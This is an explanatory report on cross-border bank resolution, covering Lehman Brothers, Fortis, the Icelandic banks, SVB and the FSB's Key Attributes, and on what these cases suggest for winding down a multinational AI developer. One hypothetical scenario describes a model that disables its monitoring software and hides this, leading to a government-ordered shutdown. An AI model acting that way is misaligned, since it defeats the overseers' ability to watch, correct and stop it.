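# Cross-border bank resolution as a model for winding down a multinational AI developer

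## What bank resolution is, and two meanings of winding down an AI developer

In bank resolution, a public authority handles a failing bank outside ordinary bankruptcy, so that essential services continue and investors bear the losses. Countries built most of the present system after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when governments bailed out large banks because they had no safe way to let them fail. The international standard comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of national authorities whose standards do not legally bind its members. The FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014), whose substance dates from 2011, lists twelve features that every country's regime should have. According to the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026), most jurisdictions have now brought their regimes into line with the standard, though funding and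 cross-border measures still cause difficulty.

The heaviest requirements fall on global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage economies well beyond their home countries. There are 29 for 2026, according to the FSB's *Resolution and Crisis Management* page. A large AI developer, meaning a company that trains AI models and sells access to them, can also have staff, data centres and customers in many countries. If such a company had to close, several governments would face the same failure, as they do with a bank. How much of the planning and powers used to resolve banks could they reuse?

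### Why a bank can fail within days

A bank takes in money that customers can withdraw at any time and lends it out for years. Savers rarely all need their money on the same day, so the bank can keep a little cash and lend the rest. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled why this arrangement is useful and why it is fragile. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) describes how a rumour of heavy withdrawals, true or false, gives every depositor a reason to withdraw first. The bank then has to sell long-term assets in a hurry, at whatever price it can get.

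A bank is illiquid when it cannot pay what falls due today, and insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. Illiquidity can quickly lead to insolvency. Suppose a bank has 16 in cash and 84 in sound loans, and owes depositors 93, which leaves its owners a stake of 7. Depositors ask for 40 in one day. The bank pays 16 from its cash and raises the other 24 by selling loans worth 32 at three-quarters of their value. It now holds 52 in loans and owes 53, so it is insolvent even though no borrower has defaulted.

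In a real crisis, officials often cannot tell whether a bank is illiquid or insolvent, because the value of its loans depends on what happens next. In his speech *The UK Bank Resolution Regime*, Andrew Bailey (2009), then an executive director of the Bank of England, said the British mortgage lender Northern Rock had a liquidity problem in 2007 and a raised chance of a solvency problem later. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements on the March weekend in 2023 when the Swiss supervisor judged it no longer viable.

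The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies with about $209 billion in assets, shows how little time authorities can have to act. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the morning after, according to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March. SVB had no daily limit on withdrawals, and its customers typically had accounts elsewhere that could receive the money at once. Its British subsidiary lost about 30% of its deposits in five or six hours.

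Diamond and Dybvig's remedy was deposit insurance, because savers have no reason to run if the state guarantees their money. Most countries now insure deposits, but usually only up to a limit (£120,000 per depositor in Britain), and a large share of SVB's deposits was above the American limit.

### Why ordinary bankruptcy does not suit a bank

In an ordinary bankruptcy, creditors have to stop collecting while a court, or someone it appoints, adds up what the company owns and pays claims in their legal order. A furniture maker's creditors can usually wait some months for their money. But a bank's creditors include its depositors, and freezing their claims cuts them off from the money they use for wages and rent.

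Bailey gave four reasons why normal insolvency procedures are inadequate for banks. They can begin only at the point of insolvency, and depositors often lose confidence before then. They are poorly suited to keeping deposits accessible and credit flowing. They take no account of harm to other banks. Finally, depositors are unusual creditors because they are very numerous and most are not market professionals. His working rule was that by first thing on Monday morning, a depositor who asks whether her money is safe must get an unqualified "yes".

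Bank failures also do slower damage. The economist Ben Bernanke, who shared the 2022 Nobel prize with Diamond and Dybvig, showed that a bank's knowledge of its borrowers is lost when the bank fails. Other lenders need years to rebuild it.

A government that finds bankruptcy too damaging to use will end up paying for a rescue instead. Bankruptcy then stops being a credible threat, according to a column on VoxEU, an economics policy site, and owners and lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful. Resolution is meant to give governments a third choice. The Banque de France's *Loss absorption for the resolution of banking crises* describes two ways it differs from liquidation by a court. An administrative authority with special legal powers is in charge instead of a judge, and it may act only if winding up the bank in the normal way would serve the public interest less well.

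Resolution also differs in timing. Under the Key Attributes, it should start once a firm is no longer viable, or is likely to become unviable, and has no reasonable prospect of recovery. It should start before the firm is insolvent on its balance sheet and before its shareholders' equity is entirely gone. Shareholders then bear losses first, followed by creditors in the same order as in liquidation. Creditors who receive less than they would have in liquidation have a right to compensation.

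Three of the authority's tools come up repeatedly in any discussion of the subject:

- Bail-in means writing down a failing bank's debt or turning it into shares, so that its creditors recapitalise it.
- A bridge institution is a temporary company, controlled by the authority, that takes over the parts of a failed firm that must keep running.
- A stay is a temporary bar on ending contracts because the other party has failed; the FSB suggests a limit of about two business days.

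Many banks would never go through any of these procedures. Ruth Smith's *Planning to fail* (2026), an account of the British regime by the Bank of England's head of resolution, gives the thresholds. Banks with more than £40 billion in assets should expect a plan based on bail-in. For banks with between £25 billion and £40 billion, the Bank decides case by case between bail-in and a transfer to a buyer or a bridge bank. Below that, the likely plan is a modified insolvency that pays insured depositors first. The Bank can depart from these plans. On a Friday, it announced that it intended to put SVB's British subsidiary into this form of insolvency, but by Monday it had sold the company to HSBC for £1.

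### What has to keep running

Resolution protects certain activities of a firm, which the FSB calls critical functions, though the firm itself may disappear. Under the FSB's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), an activity that a bank performs for outsiders is a critical function if the activity's sudden failure would probably cause them material harm, spread trouble to others or undermine general confidence. Payments are a standard example.

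To decide whether an activity is critical, authorities first ask how stopping it would affect third parties. They then look at how many other suppliers there are, whether those suppliers would want the business, and how long customers would need to switch. Last, they ask whether the bank has a large enough market share to matter. The same activity can be critical at one bank but not at another, or in one country only. Profit is not a criterion, so authorities have no reason to preserve even a bank's most profitable division if customers could replace it quickly and at little cost. The Key Attributes let authorities wind down operations they judge not to be critical.

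The critical functions would stop without what the FSB calls critical shared services, such as information technology. Another company in the group or an outside contractor may supply these services. An authority that wants to keep the payments business running therefore has to keep its computer systems running too.

### Home, host and the pull of local assets

When a bank operates in several countries, the authority in the country where the group has its head office is the home authority, and those in the other countries are host authorities. How much a host authority can do on its own depends partly on the legal form of the local business.

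A subsidiary is a separate company under local law. A subsidiary in Britain must meet British rules on capital, liquidity and governance in its own right, according to *Supervisory Statement SS1/18* from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. A branch is part of the foreign company and in principle has no capital of its own, so the PRA's *Additional considerations for the supervision and authorisation of branches* leaves capital requirements for a bank that operates in Britain only through a branch to the bank's home country.

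SVB's British business had been a branch until 2022, when it became a subsidiary. So in March 2023 the Bank of England had a company whose shares it could sell. But the subsidiary still depended on its American parent for technology and systems and could not have survived alone, so the Bank had to coordinate with the American authorities to keep it operating during the sale. For any business that runs on shared computer systems, this dependence is probably more instructive than the legal separation.

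When a banking group fails, each host country has to decide whether to trust the home authority or look after its own claimants. It can do the latter by ring-fencing, which means seizing or blocking the group's local assets for the benefit of local claimants. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010), written after the crisis in which Lehman Brothers collapsed, contrasts this territorial approach with a universal one, in which a single country resolves the whole legal entity. The committee found that actual practice matched neither approach but came closer to the territorial one, because laws and budgets are national and countries had not agreed how to share the cost of a failure.

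A host authority is in a position similar to the depositor's. Refraining from ring-fencing may be better for everyone, but only if the other hosts refrain too. The committee warned that ring-fencing in one country can put the rest of the group under more strain and cause further defaults. Its members could not agree on which approach was better, and settled on planning for a strong likelihood of ring-fencing in a crisis. Similarly, the Key Attributes encourage hosts to support the home authority's measures but preserve their power to act alone against a local branch in exceptional cases, after notifying and consulting the home authority.

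### Two ways to wind down an AI developer

"Winding down" an AI developer could mean either of two quite different things, and the banking comparison fits them unequally.

The first is a financial wind-down, the orderly closure or break-up of a developer that cannot pay its debts. A hypothetical company has its head office in California, a laboratory in London and rented data centres in Ireland and Singapore. Hospitals in a dozen countries use its model to sort incoming test results. A funding round collapses, and on Friday the company cannot pay for next week's computing power. Nothing is wrong with the model, and the hospitals need it on Monday. The creditors want whatever they can get for the company's assets, including the model weights, the file of numbers that make up the trained model.

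The second meaning is a safety shutdown, which is halting a developer's system or work because the system is judged dangerous, whatever the firm's finances. In this case, the same company has two years of cash, but its engineers discover that the model has been disabling the software that monitors it and hiding that it does so. The American government orders the company to stop running the model. Copies of the weights are on machines in Ireland and Singapore, where an American order has no direct force, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

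The aims of bank resolution fit the first case well. An authority would want to keep the service running long enough for the hospitals to move or a buyer to appear, and to leave the losses with the investors. In the second case, the authority's first task is to stop the dangerous model, and the usual trigger for resolution is missing because the company is viable. A stay that kept the data-centre contracts in force would also keep the model running unless there were further safeguards. A bridge institution might still be useful as a custodian of the weights, but it would be ordered to keep the model shut down instead of keeping a service going.

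The conflict is sharpest when a system is both dangerous and needed. The Key Attributes reserve winding down for operations that are not critical, and the hospitals' use of the model might well count as a critical function under the FSB's test. That test offers a partial solution because it considers the function and how easily others could supply it. If an older model or a rival's could sort the test results, the authority could stop the system and preserve the function. If no substitute were ready, somebody would have to choose between keeping a dangerous system running and depriving the hospitals of a function they need, and banking rules don't address that choice.

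The two cases can also occur together, because a developer that has to switch off its main product loses the income from it and may be short of money within months.

There is no known case of authorities in several countries jointly winding down an AI developer, for either reason. The Key Attributes cover only financial institutions, so applying them to an AI developer is an argument from analogy, and the analogy has to be tested separately for each tool. Bail-in, for instance, works because a large bank has debt that an authority can convert, and a developer financed almost entirely by shares would have little. Evidence from banking is also limited. In 2023 the FSB described Credit Suisse as the closest that authorities had yet come to resolving a G-SIB, but the Swiss government arranged a sale to a competitor instead.

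## 2008: Lehman Brothers fails in many countries at once

Lehman Brothers is the standard example of a large international financial group that failed without a resolution regime. It was one of the four biggest investment banks in the United States, with its head office in New York and regional headquarters in London and Tokyo. Its parent company, Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. (LBHI), filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. American authorities had special powers over failed banks with insured deposits, but an investment bank came under ordinary bankruptcy law. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision later noted that no single US agency could resolve all the group's significant companies.

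The Basel Committee counted 2,985 Lehman legal entities operating in some 50 countries. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, by Fleming and Sarkar of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2014), counts only registered subsidiaries and gives a total of 209 in 21 countries. It also reports that the insolvency laws of more than eighty jurisdictions applied to the group's foreign companies. By mid-2009, about 75 insolvency proceedings were running at the same time, according to The Royal Gazette's *Lehman strikes protocol agreement for dealing with foreign entities*.

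### An unplanned bankruptcy

Lehman's managers barely prepared for bankruptcy, partly because they still hoped for a buyer and partly because they feared that planning for failure would help cause it. According to Fleming and Sarkar, the firm was still buying back its own shares in early 2008 and decided in August against hiring bankruptcy lawyers. It hired them on 10 September, five days before the filing. The court-appointed examiner reported that the abruptness of the filing may have cost the estate as much as $75 billion.

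Many of the firm's leaders also expected a rescue, because the government had helped to arrange one for the investment bank Bear Stearns in March. In *The Orderly Liquidation of Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc.*, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2011), the US agency that insures deposits and resolves failed banks, describes a six-month plan to unwind the firm, which assumed help from the New York Fed. On 14 September the New York Fed told Lehman that it would not provide funding unless Barclays, a British bank, bought the firm. Barclays had found $52 billion of assets that it considered overvalued, and British regulators would not let it proceed without first holding a shareholder vote. The deal collapsed the same day.

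In London, the directors of Lehman Brothers International (Europe), or LBIE, the group's main European broker, first discussed a possible failure with accountants from PwC that Sunday afternoon. The accountants had less than 24 hours with LBIE's staff and records before they took charge of the company, according to PwC's *Joint Administrators’ Proposals for Achieving the Purpose of Administration* (2008).

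### London wakes up without money

LBHI managed nearly all of the group's cash from New York and made payments on behalf of its subsidiaries. This is efficient in normal times, since a group needs less spare cash if its companies share it. But at about 12.30 am on Monday, LBHI told LBIE that the payments would stop. LBIE could not make the payments due that day. Its directors applied for administration, a British procedure in which insolvency practitioners take over a company and run it for its creditors, and the High Court made the order at 7.56 am.

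The administrators had to borrow $100 million to pay salaries and other essential costs. Some payments that other firms owed LBIE were already on their way and went to LBHI instead. PwC asked a New York court to order the return of $8 billion, according to City A.M.'s *Administrators*.

The group's American broker, Lehman Brothers Inc. (LBI), also depended on LBHI, but it kept operating until 19 September because the New York Fed lent it money. That gave Barclays, which had just failed to buy the whole group, time to buy much of LBI's business. The Basel Committee concluded that a large international firm needs a source of cash to wind down in an orderly way, and that the source may have to be a government. An AI developer that could not pay for next week's computing power would also need a source of cash.

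LBIE had branches of its own in 12 countries, and some of the host authorities held on to what they found there. PwC gives three examples:

- South Korea's regulator suspended the Seoul branch on 16 September, which prevented the administrators from reaching assets of about $400 million.
- The Bank of France held $67 million until the administrators agreed to honour the severance packages of local staff.
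- The Swiss regulator froze $45 million until it knew what the local branch owed and how the administrators would deal with those debts.

All three are forms of ring-fencing, and they kept money from administrators who were borrowing to pay wages. The Korean order came one day after the bankruptcy, which shows how fast a host authority can act alone. That speed would help in a safety shutdown of an AI developer, because a host government could stop a local data centre without waiting for the home authority.

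### Client assets that nobody could return

Many of LBIE's customers were hedge funds, which left their securities with LBIE and borrowed money against them. LBIE's contracts often allowed it to lend or pledge the same securities to somebody else, a practice called rehypothecation. For example, a fund might leave shares worth 100 with its broker and borrow 40, and the broker might then pledge some of the shares to a bank to raise cash. If the broker fails, the bank may keep or sell the shares it holds, and the fund may no longer own them and instead be one of the broker's many creditors.

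To find out who owned what, PwC had to establish whether LBIE had passed on each client's securities, whether it had stayed within the limit in the client's contract, and whether it had recorded them in the wrong account. LBIE had about 500 hedge fund relationships, covering more than 1,300 funds. It held over 11,000 different securities at 97 depositories, and there were more than 3,500 discrepancies between its records and theirs. Its systems also showed trades as complete on the agreed date even if the securities had never arrived, so the administrators had to correct the books for some 140,000 failed trades.

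Clients wanted their property back at once. The administrators told the court that they could not simply return it, because LBIE might have a claim on it. PwC explained in a witness statement that some clients owed money to LBIE or to other Lehman companies, and that their assets secured those debts. Returning an asset too early would have favoured one client at the expense of LBIE's other creditors.

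LBIE's customers also had American securities held in the United States by LBI, which went into its own liquidation on 19 September. According to the FDIC, the main American settlement organisation reversed that day's transfers for customers whose accounts were moving out of LBI, which exposed $468 million of customer assets to seizure. A court order restored the transfers only in February 2009.

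Almost ten months after the failure, virtually all the assets of LBIE's hedge fund clients were still stuck there, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Wrapping Up Lehman* (2009). PwC proposed a scheme that would have bound every claimant if creditors with 75% of the assets by value approved it. The English courts ruled that they had no power to approve it because it would compromise the clients' property rights, as *PwC sets timetable for returning Lehman trust assets* reports. PwC then offered a voluntary agreement of almost 400 pages. The UK Supreme Court ruled on some questions about client money in February 2012, according to Global Insolvency's *Lehman Brothers*.

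### Derivatives contracts that ended at once

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share, a currency or an interest rate. Lehman was party to more than 900,000 of them. Most were private agreements with individual counterparties, and LBHI typically guaranteed those that its subsidiaries signed. Under the standard terms, a guarantor's bankruptcy counted as a default. LBHI's filing therefore let counterparties end their contracts with subsidiaries that had not yet failed.

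US law exempted derivatives from the automatic stay that stops other creditors from collecting during a bankruptcy, so the counterparties could end their contracts without waiting. According to PwC, they had ended about 20,000 of LBIE's roughly 63,000 private contracts on shares and interest rates by 10 October 2008.

A dealer usually balances each contract with another that gains when the first one loses, so if counterparties end only one side, the dealer is left with the risk on the other. According to the FDIC, this happened at LBI, which held exchange-traded energy contracts to offset risks in other Lehman companies. When the private contracts that carried those risks ended, LBI had to sell its own positions with nothing to balance them.

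Each ended contract also needed a closing value, and the counterparty usually proposed it. Fleming and Sarkar found that smaller counterparties ended their contracts within weeks, though some were still waiting for final settlement years later. For the large institutions, just ending the contracts took several years. Their article includes an estimate that Lehman lost 70% of the $48 billion that derivatives counterparties owed it. They also report a contrary view that the final loss may have been small, because the court later overturned some counterparties' overstated claims. Regulators have since required large banks to accept short stays on such contracts.

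### Shared systems and staff

Lehman organised its work by line of business, and a single team or computer system often served companies in several countries. LBI formally employed much of the group's staff, including people at foreign subsidiaries, and owned key computer systems that the whole group used. LBIE's British operations relied on more than 2,000 software applications, some hosted in New York, with support from developers in India and Sweden. The system that controlled entry to the London headquarters also ran in the United States.

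Barclays took ownership of LBI's assets on 22 September, one week after the bankruptcy. The quick sale preserved a working business and moved customers' accounts to a solvent owner. But the other estates still needed the people and records that had gone to Barclays. The Independent's *Untangling Lehman's assets* reports that Tony Lomas, the lead administrator of LBIE, complained that the sale had "disenfranchised" them because the American estate no longer held vital information.

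The London administrators also quickly sold LBIE's share-trading business to Nomura, a Japanese bank, in a deal that transferred some 2,400 staff from across Lehman's European operations. This time the contract required the buyer to provide services to the estate. LBIE also had to negotiate service agreements with LBHI and Barclays while it was in dispute with the American estates over money. According to PwC's *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration)*, the administrators reduced their dependence on outside computer services in 2011 and saved more than $200 million a year.

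The systems stayed on after the failure, but traders stopped entering the market data that the systems needed. The administrators had to bring the records up to date before they could sell anything. PwC also needed help from overseas Lehman staff, over whom it had no authority, to work out LBIE's financial position.

This is probably the Lehman problem with the closest parallel in an AI developer. A London subsidiary could own its office and customer contracts but depend on a model, engineers and access controls in California. If an American court approved the sale of the California business to a competitor within a week, the British administrators would have little left to run unless the sale contract guaranteed them continued service. In Accountancy Age's *Lehman sparks call to shield collapsed banks*, Lomas advised banks to include a procedure for incoming administrators in their disaster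 recovery plans.

### Many courts and a voluntary protocol

No court had authority over the whole group. Each insolvency official had a legal duty to the creditors of one company, and Lehman companies were among each other's largest creditors. An official who shared information or gave up a claim for the good of the group could breach that duty. The Basel Committee found that coordination among the proceedings had been "limited, at best".

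LBHI proposed common principles for cooperating, sharing information and preserving the value of assets. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes the resulting protocol, signed on 26 May 2009, as a non-binding statement of intentions and guidelines. Morgan Lewis lists signatories from the United States, Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. InvestmentNews' *Lehman bankruptcy hits stumbling block* adds Japan and Switzerland, but according to The Royal Gazette, LBHI's lawyer told the New York court that officials from those two countries and Bermuda had not yet joined. The court approved the protocol anyway.

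LBIE's administrators refused to sign. Their lawyers had told creditors in April that joining was not in LBIE's interests at that time. Lomas said his team was cooperating with other Lehman officials, but he thought even a non-binding text would create "moral obligations" that could conflict with his duty to LBIE's creditors. According to City A.M.'s *PwC in fight with US firms over Lehman*, the American side wanted all creditors to go through the same procedures, while PwC wanted to follow local rules.

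The refusal mattered because LBIE was one of the largest companies in the group. Its disputes with other Lehman companies ended in separate settlements, the most important in February 2013. LBIE expected to recover about $9.1 billion from LBI under one settlement. Another, with Lehman Brothers Finance, cut that company's claim on LBIE from about $8.4 billion to $0.5 billion. Until it resolved claims this large, LBIE could not know how much it could pay anyone else.

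Lomas's position was reasonable given his duties, so a voluntary protocol among officials was a weak remedy. The protocol came eight months after the failure, when the estates already had opposing interests. Governments that wanted AI developers' creditors or customers to benefit from cooperation would have to agree on it earlier and change the duties of the officials in charge.

### What creditors recovered

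The results varied greatly among Lehman companies. The LBHI figures below are estimates from its January 2011 reorganisation plan, which the FDIC cites. The other figures come from Fleming and Sarkar and from PwC.

| Claimants | Recovery |
|---|---|
| LBHI shareholders and subordinated creditors | Nothing |
| LBHI senior unsecured creditors | 21.4% |
| LBHI other unsecured creditors | 11.2% to 16.6% |
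| Creditors of three Lehman derivatives companies | 100% |
| LBIE unsecured creditors | 25.2% in November 2012, 68.5% by June 2013, 100% in 2014, and interest later |

The first estimate for the American bankruptcy was that creditors would recover about 21% of $362 billion in valid claims, losing some $286 billion. Payments had reached about 28% by the time Fleming and Sarkar wrote. They still considered the recovery for LBHI's senior creditors below average by historical standards, even after allowing for the state of the economy.

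Advisers' fees in the American bankruptcy passed $1 billion in little more than two years. PwC's fees for LBIE probably exceeded £50 million in the first 14 weeks, according to Accountancy Age's *PwC readies report on Lehman wind-down*. LBIE's administration lasted 17 years. It ended after a court hearing on 8 October 2025, according to PwC's *Other Notices*, and the company then entered a solvent liquidation.

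LBIE eventually repaid its ordinary creditors in full, with interest, and distributed £244 million to its shareholder in 2020 and 2021. But its creditors waited more than four years for their first payment, and a fund that cannot sell its shares for that long may itself fail. The surplus suggests that LBIE was illiquid in September 2008 but may not have been insolvent, though asset prices had years to recover before the surplus emerged. If it was solvent, a few weeks of funding might have prevented much of the damage.

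Creditors paid "in full" could also lose money, because the administrators paid claims in sterling at the 2008 exchange rate. For example, a creditor owed $1.8 million when a pound was worth $1.80 would have a claim for £1 million. If the pound had fallen to $1.60 by the time of payment, the creditor would receive only $1.6 million. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that creditors had no claim for such currency losses. Part of LBIE's money also came from settlements with other Lehman companies, whose own creditors would otherwise have received more.

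Recovery rates also leave out the harm to people who were never Lehman's creditors. Lehman's failure set off a run on American money market funds that later payments to its creditors could not undo. One of these funds, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt, a little over 1% of its assets. Its investors tried to withdraw about $40 billion in two days. The fund cut the value of its shares from $1 to 97 cents, and savers then withdrew about $310 billion from similar funds within a week. The US Treasury had to guarantee money market funds temporarily.

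### Would a resolution regime have worked better?

In 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Title II of the act lets the FDIC take over a failing financial company whose collapse would threaten the financial system, even if it is not a bank. In its 2011 paper, the FDIC described how it could have used these powers on Lehman.

FDIC staff would have been inside the firm from March 2008, studying its resolution plan and assets. The authorities would have told the board that no bailout was coming and given it until July to raise capital or find a buyer. In August the FDIC would have invited bids. Buyers could have bid for the whole firm, with the receivership sharing losses on the worst assets, or for the firm without those assets. In September, LBHI would have gone into receivership and its business would have passed to the winning bidder, which the FDIC assumed would be Barclays.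 Barclays would also have taken over LBHI's guarantees, so derivatives counterparties would have had little reason to terminate their contracts.

The FDIC estimated that ordinary creditors would have recovered 97 cents on the dollar. LBHI had $20 billion of equity and $15 billion of subordinated debt, which could absorb $35 billion of losses before other creditors lost anything. Potential buyers had doubts about $50 billion to $70 billion of assets, and the FDIC assumed these assets would lose $40 billion. The remaining $5 billion loss would have fallen on creditors with claims of $175 billion, who would have lost about 3 cents on the dollar.

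William Kroener, a former general counsel of the FDIC, objected in *Comment on Orderly Liquidation under Title II of Dodd-Frank and Chapter 14* (2012) that the FDIC's estimate credited the agency with knowledge that investigators gained only after the failure. The estimate also assumed that all the assets outside the doubtful group would keep their value. If the other $150 billion or so had fallen by a tenth, the same calculation would give only about 89 cents.

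Kroener also doubted that the FDIC would have had enough money. The act limits the FDIC's borrowing in the first 30 days, or until it has valued the firm, to 10% of the firm's consolidated assets. For Lehman that would have been roughly $64 billion, and Kroener thought the firm would have needed more immediately. FDIC staff replied that the agency could guarantee private loans instead.

Timing was another point of dispute. Naked Capitalism's *On Dubious Defenses of the FDIC’s Lehman Resolution Plan* (2011) argued that the FDIC needs other agencies' approval to use Title II, and that market participants would protect themselves before it could finish preparing. The FDIC answered that everyone already knew Lehman was in trouble, and that its staff would not attract notice if they were permanently stationed at every large firm.

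The most important assumption for a cross-border failure is that foreign authorities would have cooperated. The FDIC said it would have talked to them in advance, particularly about ring-fencing at LBIE, but nothing would have obliged them to refrain from it. The FDIC also conceded in a footnote that Title II might not stop counterparties from ending contracts under English law. Kroener pointed out that substantial funds had been trapped abroad, and that FDIC staff saw little chance of an international treaty.

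The 97-cent figure is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate. The argument for preparing in advance is stronger. One lawyer told American Banker that the paper showed the new procedure was better than bankruptcy, though it did not prove an end to "too big to fail". Kroener preferred a reformed bankruptcy procedure and said resolution plans would be at least as useful under it.

### Fortis and the Icelandic banks

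Governments stepped in when two other banks failed in the autumn of 2008. Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch group with large subsidiaries in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, lost access to overnight loans from other banks in the last week of September. The Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses. Belgium took almost all of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell 75% of it to the French bank BNP Paribas, which also took a majority of the Luxembourg bank.

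The split kept the banks open, but it followed national borders. The Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together for years, yet the Basel Committee found that they judged the situation and its urgency differently. Neither country had the power to override shareholders in an emergency, which the FSB's later standard calls for. In December a Brussels court suspended the sale to BNP Paribas and ruled that shareholders had to approve all three deals. The shareholders refused at first, and the parties completed a renegotiated sale only in May 2009.

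Governments could avoid a break-up by acting together. When Dexia, another cross-border bank, ran into difficulty that autumn, Belgium, France and Luxembourg jointly guaranteed its borrowing, in shares of 60.5%, 36.5% and 3%. They divided the guarantee roughly according to who already owned the bank.

Iceland's banks had grown too large for the country to rescue. Landsbanki took savings from British customers through Icesave, an internet account run from a London branch. The Icelandic authorities took control of Landsbanki on 7 October 2008 and protected deposits in Iceland. The next day, the British Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain, using powers in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Britain then compensated Icesave's retail savers itself.

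Host authorities had reason to distrust what they heard from Iceland that week. On 8 October, Iceland's regulator told its German counterpart that Kaupthing, the country's other big international bank, would give its German branch enough money to cover all deposits. The next day, the Icelandic regulator took control of Kaupthing, and Germany stopped payments at the branch.

Britain had already closed Kaupthing's British subsidiary to new business and moved its internet deposits to another bank, ING Direct. These measures protected savers in Britain but not those on the Isle of Man, where the subsidiary owned a small bank. That bank had about 10,000 depositors with some £840 million, and more than £590 million of its assets were frozen in Britain. The island's government offered the depositors partial compensation of up to £150 million, or 7.5% of the island's annual economic output.

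## 2009 to 2014: an international standard and a standing group of authorities for each bank

After the failures of 2008, the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, tried to agree on how countries would cooperate the next time an international bank failed. At a summit in London in April 2009, its leaders endorsed principles for managing a crisis at a cross-border bank. They also created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to replace the Financial Stability Forum, the smaller body that had written the principles. The FSB's members include finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G20 countries and a few other financial centres, such as Switzerland and Singapore.

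At the Pittsburgh summit that September, the leaders asked for tools to resolve financial groups and limit the damage from their failure. In response, the FSB set up its Resolution Steering Group in 2010, where national officials write standards, share experience and monitor whether large banks could go through resolution.

The FSB adopted the Key Attributes in October 2011, and G20 leaders endorsed them at Cannes in early November as "a new international standard for resolution regimes". In 2014 the FSB added annexes on information sharing, insurers, client assets and market infrastructure such as payment systems. In April 2024 it added guidance on paying for the resolution of a clearing house, a company that stands between the two sides of a trade. The text of the twelve attributes has not changed since 2011. The annexes are guidance, not part of the standard, but they contain most of the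 detail on how authorities should cooperate.

### What the Key Attributes contain

The twelve attributes fall into five groups by function:

| Function | Attributes, with the FSB's numbering |
|---|---|
| Who is covered and who is in charge | Scope (1), resolution authority (2) |
| What the authority can do and how to pay for it | Resolution powers (3), funding (6) |
| Protection for creditors, trading partners and clients | Set-off, netting, collateral and client assets (4), safeguards (5) |
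| Preparation | Resolvability assessments (10), recovery and resolution planning (11) |
| Cooperation between countries | Cross-border law (7), crisis management groups (8), cooperation agreements (9), information sharing (12) |

The standard covers any financial institution whose failure could be systemically significant, including an investment bank like Lehman. It also covers the institution's holding company, the local branches of foreign firms, and unregulated companies in the group that are significant to the group's business. A subsidiary that only runs computer systems could therefore come under the authority's powers.

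The FSB lists twelve general powers that an authority should have. These are the main ones:

- Take control of the firm, directly or through an administrator.
- Replace directors and senior managers, and recover bonuses from those responsible.
- Override the rights of shareholders, who held up the sale of Fortis for months.
- Transfer assets, debts and contracts to a buyer without anyone's consent.
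- Set up a bridge institution, and later sell it or wind it down.
- Require other companies in the group to keep supplying essential services to the failed company or its buyer.
- Impose a stay on the ending of contracts.
- Bail in creditors.

An authority can combine these powers and apply different ones to different parts of the business. If it closes a bank, customers should regain access to their payment accounts and segregated money promptly, for example within seven days. LBIE's hedge fund clients were still waiting after almost ten months.

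Courts have a smaller role than they did in 2008. The law should not let a judge reverse a measure that the authority took in good faith and within its powers. A court can award compensation instead.

The standard also changes officials' duties to other countries. LBIE's administrators refused to sign the Lehman protocol because of their duty to one company's creditors. Under the Key Attributes, an authority's legal mandate should strongly encourage it to cooperate with foreign authorities, and the authority should consider how its actions affect financial stability abroad. Its staff should have legal protection when they act in good faith to support a foreign resolution. Countries should also have a fast process for recognition, which means legally accepting a resolution measure taken in another country.

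### Inside a crisis management group

A crisis management group (CMG) is a standing group of home and key host authorities for one bank. The Key Attributes call for every G-SIB to have one. Its members should include supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and deposit insurers from countries where the bank has companies that are "material to its resolution". A country does not qualify just because the bank is important to it.

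In practice, membership of the groups is somewhat narrower than the standard. According to the FSB's *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2021), the groups generally include resolution authorities and supervisors, but only some include central banks, deposit insurers or finance ministries. The home authority usually handles contact with its own finance ministry. Leaving the ministry out of the group could be a weakness in a crisis, because the ministry may have to decide within hours whether to lend public money.

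The home authority chairs the group and prepares the agenda, often after asking the hosts what they want to discuss. Every group meets at least once a year, and many meet in person for a full day. The bank's managers typically present their progress on particular problems, such as how they would value the bank's assets over a weekend. Some groups then meet without the bank to compare views and agree on questions. Afterwards the home authority may send the bank a letter setting out the group's joint priorities.

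The members also review the bank's resolution plan and look for obstacles to carrying it out. Under the Key Attributes, top officials from the home and host authorities should review the overall strategy at least once a year, and senior officials should do the same for the operational plan. This requirement is meant to prevent specialists from writing a plan that their superiors never see.

Some groups have written playbooks, which set out what each authority would have to decide, in what order and with what information. In 2019 the Swiss regulator FINMA held a workshop on whether a bank in resolution could move spare cash between its companies and countries, something the Lehman companies could not do. But in 2021, ten years after the FSB adopted the standard, most groups had not yet tested their playbooks.

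The FSB based its account on a survey of twelve jurisdictions in late 2020, counting the EU's banking union as one. All said the groups were achieving their overall objectives. They were judging their own work, however, and no G-SIB had failed since the groups began. The first serious test came with Credit Suisse, whose group started meeting intensively in the summer of 2022.

Personal relationships between members also seem to matter. When the pandemic forced the groups to meet online, the FSB found that meetings worked well because many members already knew and trusted each other. It suggested that the groups keep meeting in person at least once a year.

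### Cooperation agreements and confidential information

Each group should have a written cooperation agreement for its bank. The agreement names the authorities and the parts of the bank it covers, sets out who does what before and during a crisis, and states whether it is legally binding. The authorities should disclose that the agreement exists, but they do not have to publish its contents.

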